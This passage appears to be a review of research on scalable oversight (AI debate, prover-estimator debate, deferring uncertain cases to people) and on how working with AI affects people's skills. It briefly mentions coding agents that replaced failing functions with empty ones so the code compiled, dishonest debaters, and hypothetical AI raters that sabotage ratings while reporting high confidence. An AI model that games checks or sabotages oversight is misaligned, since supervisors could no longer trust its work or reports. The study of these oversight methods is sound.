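| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and advisers | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters and advisers | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% (63% before) | 60% (61% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% (41% before) | 49% (51% before) |

Debate did better in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the AI advisers of 2023 were poor at arguing for wrong answers, so the judges needed less protection from them. The AI debaters also barely responded to each other's points.

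In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more with a more persuasive adviser and became less accurate as a result, according to Recchia and colleagues. In debate, however, judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This is some of the best evidence for the assumption behind debate, but again the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

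The evidence that debate helps is weaker when there is no hidden text to quote. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker models as judges, found that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. A quotation from a hidden story gives the judge concrete evidence to weigh, but when the debaters' only advantage is better reasoning, the judge has to assess reasoning that may be too difficult to follow.

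The 2026 experiment had no hidden text either, and its 16-point gain is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers from 92 judges, and 92 coin tosses would give at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. By chance, the debate group also started with more wrong answers than the consultancy group, so it had more to correct. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, got 85% of the same claims right before reading any debate, so a person who trusted Sonnet would have done far better by asking it.

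Combining several judges helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 46% of the time before the debate and 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve the results further. Confidence was also informative. Judges who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

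Comparing debate with consultancy also makes debate look better than it might in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is much like a judge in consultancy. But a real model is usually right much more than half the time, so a judge who defers to it will do well on average. Debate would also have to do better than deference, or at least catch errors that a deferring judge would miss.

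An honest debater can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that how true evidence is framed can change how a judge interprets it. Ought's judges had a similar problem when they saw accurate quotations without the rest of the film review. The difficulty may grow with the gap in ability between the judge and the AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in four games Engels and colleagues studied in 2025, debate did best among the methods compared at a given gap, but every method worked less often as the supervised system got stronger.

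### Arguments too long to check

A person cannot follow an argument with a million steps, so in recursive debate one debater splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other picks the one that seems false. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. The honest debater can win only by finding the false part.

Sometimes neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose the debate is about whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no divisor.

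Exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. Finding it would mean factoring the number, which neither side can do in a reasonable time. The honest debater has to guess which range to challenge, and will choose an empty one 999 times out of 1,000. The judge can't reject every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because that would reject sound arguments too.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. The second, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to pick the false one. The prover then chooses an estimate to challenge, and the debate continues on that part. If the prover can't tell the false part from the true ones either, it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, so a flaw hidden from both sides no longer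 gives the dishonest side an easy win.

However, the main assumption in their proof is that the argument is stable, meaning that tiny errors in the estimates do not change its conclusion. An argument with 1,000 parts that must all be true is not stable. If the estimator gives each part a 99.9% chance of being true and treats the parts as independent, it will give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right, even if every part is true. An honest prover would need a different argument for the same conclusion, such as one in which several lines of evidence support each other. Some true claims may have no stable argument.

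The proof is also about idealised debaters. Real judges can get even a small check wrong. The experiments with human judges used short debates, so they do not test whether people could use this method.

### Combining people's ratings with the AI's

In a form of learning to defer, a supervisor has people judge only the cases where the AI is unsure, rather than helping them judge every case. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by its Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or not. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the same rating.

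The researchers kept the AI's rating when confidence was above 62%. People rated the remaining 280 sentences and were right on 71% of them, compared with 61% for the AI.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, but people saw the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

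Both combinations beat the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

They also compared nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. The only kind that significantly improved people's overall accuracy was showing them search results with selected quotations, without the AI's verdict or reasoning. This raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's own rating was right, and left it about the same when the rating was wrong. With nine kinds of help, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one would look this good by chance alone. But a real benefit is plausible, because a quotation can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

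Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict had a larger effect in both directions. People's accuracy rose to about 85% when the AI was right and fell below the unaided level when it was wrong. A one-round debate made no clear difference in either case, and people may have ignored it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it.

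In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice and scored 83% alone on the full set, up from 75%. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly worse. Practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The people who saw the evidence also did the task later than those who did not, so some of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3% may come from practice.

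*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found the same danger in a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items, and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78%. People's errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60), so people could still contribute something that a second AI could not.

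That contribution was smaller when raters had either kind of help the researchers tried. One method showed raters three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other split the task into parts and filled in those the model was confident about. On questions the model got wrong, groups were right about 36% of the time without help and 21% or 22% of the time with it. Groups without help recognised 90% of the detailed unsafe plans, while groups with help recognised 81% and 85%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop.

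Choosing between the answers afterwards worked no better. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the teams averaged 0.3 points below their better member.

Another weakness of choosing cases by the AI's confidence is that people never see the answers on which the AI is confident and wrong. Jain and colleagues want to keep people involved partly because future AI raters might sabotage the ratings. Such a system could report high confidence in the ratings it had sabotaged, so people would also need to check a random sample of the confident answers.

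## What skills does working with AI demand, and does the work build or erode them?

Doing a task well and doing it well with AI are partly separate abilities. People who do well with AI seem to be good at working out what information it has and what they need to add. In an experiment, programmers who had AI help learned less about a new tool than those who worked without it. It is less clear whether experts lose skills they already have, because the best-known study can't rule out other causes.

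### Which skills the work demands

Experiments on human-AI teams point to six skills, mostly by showing what goes wrong without them. People first have to choose what to delegate, but the consultants who used GPT-4 could not tell which of two similar-looking tasks it would fail. People also have to divide up the work and specify it. When Sumner asked his agents for code that compiled, some replaced failing functions with empty ones, so he had to specify what he wanted more precisely. People have to supply context, but many who described symptoms to a medical chatbot left out something important. To decide what to include, people need some idea of what information the AI already has.

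Checking an AI's output is hard. People who checked GPT-4's long answers online became more confident even in the wrong ones. People also have to judge their own ability, because they should overrule an AI only when they are more likely to be right than it is.

These failures don't prove that some people are better than others at working with AI, since someone who forgets to mention a symptom may be in a hurry. To show that working with AI is a skill, researchers have to find people who consistently do it better, including some who are no better than others at the task itself.

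### Solo ability and ability with AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) looked for such differences in data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI. Help from GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points, and help from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. These gains are augmentation, meaning improvement over people working alone, though Riedl and Weidmann call them synergy.

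Raw scores can't show who works well with AI, because someone who happened to get easy questions while using it would look like a skilled user. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher than the difficulty and 88% if it is two units higher. Riedl and Weidmann assigned each person two ability scores, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly alone. If Ana's score with AI is two units above the question's difficulty and Ben's is one unit above, Ana will be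 right 88% of the time and Ben 73%.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that solo ability alone did not determine how well people did with AI. Treating solo ability and ability with AI as separate clearly fit the data better than treating them as one, by about five times the standard error.

The people who gained most on the questions the AI could solve also tended to gain most on those it could not, with a correlation of 0.80 (0.53 to 0.96). This suggests that the good users were not just copying the AI's answers, which would have given them an advantage only on the questions it could solve.

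Perspective-taking, which psychologists call theory of mind, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. Here it means inferring what the AI does and doesn't know and adapting to it. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's replies varied with how much perspective-taking the user showed from moment to moment. This makes it less likely that fixed differences between people, such as intelligence, explain the whole result. But nobody was assigned to take the AI's perspective, so the people who did may also have written more clearly or tried harder.

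The people who did best on their own also had the best results with AI, although those who did worst on their own gained the most from it. A model's accuracy on its own did not predict the accuracy of people using it on the 396 questions in *ChatBench*, a dataset of 7,336 conversations that Riedl and Weidmann appear to have used.

### Three styles of working

In *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, Randazzo and colleagues studied consultants who all had the same task and the same AI tools but used them very differently. The researchers sorted them into three styles. (A centaur here is a consultant who uses AI selectively, not a chess player with an engine.)

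| Style | How they used AI | Share of consultants | Quality of the work | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | In a continuous exchange at every stage | About 60% | Persuasive, but the AI sometimes talked them into wrong answers | New skills in using AI |
| Centaurs | For chosen subtasks, keeping the analysis for themselves | About 14% | Persuasive, and less often misled by the AI | More expertise in their own field |
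| Self-automators | For most of the work | The remaining quarter or so | Less persuasive | Neither |

According to Fortune (2026), some of the cyborgs checked the AI's answers by asking the AI itself, which confidently justified its mistakes. A better check would use something outside the conversation, such as the original data.

The consultants chose their own styles, so the table can't show that adopting a style would produce the same results. Consultants who already knew the subject well could more easily do the analysis themselves, and their knowledge would also have protected them from bad advice. On EdTech's *Interesting Reads This Week* (2026) also cautions that the sample was narrow and the styles are not rigid categories. A single task gives people little time to gain expertise, so the last column is a weak guide to the effects of working in each style for years.

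### Cyborgism

"Cyborg" has a more specific meaning in AI safety. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus proposed that safety researchers use language models to extend their thinking while keeping control of its direction. They feared that building AI research assistants with goals of their own would speed up the arrival of dangerous AI agents.

Kees and janus wanted to use base models, which are trained only to predict how a text continues, not yet to behave as assistants. A base model tends to drift off topic and may continue the same text in very different ways. These are faults in an assistant, but Kees and janus saw them as strengths in a source of ideas, as long as a person supplied the purpose.

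janus built a program called Loom for this. A researcher looking for objections to a plan might write the opening of a discussion between experts and have the model continue it eight times. The researcher picks the most promising continuation, perhaps changes a few words, and asks for eight more. If a branch leads nowhere, the researcher returns to an earlier point and tries another. Loom saves all the branches as a tree, and janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages.

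Choosing among a model's continuations gives a person a lot of control over the text. Someone who picks one of eight continuations for each of 20 paragraphs selects one of more than a billion billion (8²⁰) possible texts without writing a word. But they can choose only from the eight continuations the model offers each time.

Writing with a language model such as GPT-3 requires predicting how the model will continue, knowing where to branch, and recognising a good idea in a strange text. janus developed these skills by using GPT-3 intensively for about six months, at first for hours a day. Once janus could see up to a dozen continuations side by side, the texts improved so much that janus wrongly suspected someone had upgraded the model.

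There is little other evidence that the method works, and Kees and janus admit that most of it is anecdotal. janus found GPT-3 too weak to help much with safety research directly, and valued the experience mainly for what it taught about language models. A proper test would compare researchers using Loom with similar researchers using an ordinary chatbot or no AI.

One of the two main objections from readers of the proposal was that nobody knows how to tell whether the person stays in control. Kees and janus wrote that the person is the only one steering, but janus's own account suggests otherwise. A person can approve every paragraph and still end up with a text they would not have chosen. janus almost always expected the purpose of a text to change along the way. Before janus built Loom, a story by GPT-3 produced an operating manual for a similar device, though janus had not planned for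 a manual.

The other objection was that the person slows the work down. If reading and choosing take up 40% of the time, even an infinitely fast model can make the whole process at most 2.5 times as fast. One reader would have been very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50%, and expected that agents that don't wait for a person would overtake it.

Kees and janus recognised that a record of a person's choices is good data for training a model to make those choices, so people would always be tempted to automate the part of the work that was meant to keep them in charge. Their method probably involves a person more closely than approving a finished answer would, but it doesn't protect against that temptation.

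### Learning a new skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could ask GPT-4o for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

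The programmers who had AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who didn't, or about 15 percentage points (p = 0.010). They took about 23 minutes to do the tasks and the others took about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most when supervising AI. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

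Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI by how they used it.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
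| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The table suggests that people can use AI without losing much learning if they also try to understand its answers. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. A programmer curious enough to ask how the code works might have scored well anyway. The researchers randomly chose who had AI, so the experiment can show that access to AI reduced learning on average. They would have to assign people to ask for explanations to show that doing so prevents the loss.

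The programmers earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible. Employees with a deadline are in a similar position, but someone who expects to use Trio for years has more reason to learn it. The programmers took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later.

The people with AI rated their own learning lower on average than the people without AI did, so they seem to have had some idea of what they had missed. But an average can't show whether each person knew how much they had learned. Asking people to predict their own quiz scores would test this better. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were much worse at judging themselves, since they thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. People may find it easier to notice that they haven't understood something than to estimate how long a task would have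 taken without help.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) similarly concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two chatbots with high-school mathematics students. The plain chatbot harmed their learning, but a version with safeguards for teaching largely avoided the harm. People can also do more with AI without learning more. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled consultants without technical training to do data science. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants lost the extra ability when they lost the AI.

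### Losing an old skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills they already have, as distinct from failing to learn new ones, comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that detects adenomas during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those they did without it in the three months after.

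According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work without AI.

The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a detection rate of 25.3% with AI, also below the earlier 28.4%. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. So either the Polish doctors' skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

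The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for this and similar differences between the patients. They could not adjust for everything that might have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect how many adenomas they found.

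Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so the doctors may instead have changed their habits. Zhou cites a study in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping, and someone who gets used to this might search less widely without AI too. Such a habit might be easier to correct than a lost skill would be to regain. It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

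*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no such decline. At a single centre where half the examination rooms had AI, the detection rate without AI held steady from 2021 to 2023. The result is reassuring because the study covers a much longer period, but a steady rate could still hide a loss if the doctors would otherwise have improved.

A trial could settle the question by randomly choosing which doctors use AI, letting both groups work for several months, and then testing everyone without it. Once the Polish centres had AI, they randomly chose which days to use it. That can show whether AI helps during an examination, but not how it affects a doctor's skill, because the same doctors worked on both kinds of day. Suitable evidence is also scarce in other fields. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the randomised studies are small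 and that the large datasets don't measure skill.

### Can training help?

Berger and colleagues found that most experiments on human-AI teams gave people little chance to learn how to work with the AI. The disappointing average results may therefore partly reflect inexperience.

A short lesson may not be enough, though. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, some consultants who had GPT-4 also received an overview of how to write prompts for it. On the brand question, where GPT-4's answers tended to mislead people, about 60% of the consultants who received the overview were right, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 without it. Learning to get better-looking answers may have made the consultants more willing to believe them.

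Practice at a task can help the person without helping the human-AI team, as happened with Google DeepMind's fact-checkers. MIT Sloan suggests that companies show people how uncertain the AI is, or have them answer a few questions before they talk to it. Both ideas are plausible, but showing those fact-checkers the AI's confidence and reasoning made them perform worse.

Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest teaching people to work out what the AI is missing instead. A trial could have one group practise writing instructions for a colleague who knows nothing about the problem, while another group spends the same time practising the task. Both groups would then work on new problems with and without AI, and the AI would also work on those problems alone. The researchers should repeat the test without AI some months later, because training that improves the team could still leave people less able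 to notice when the AI is wrong.
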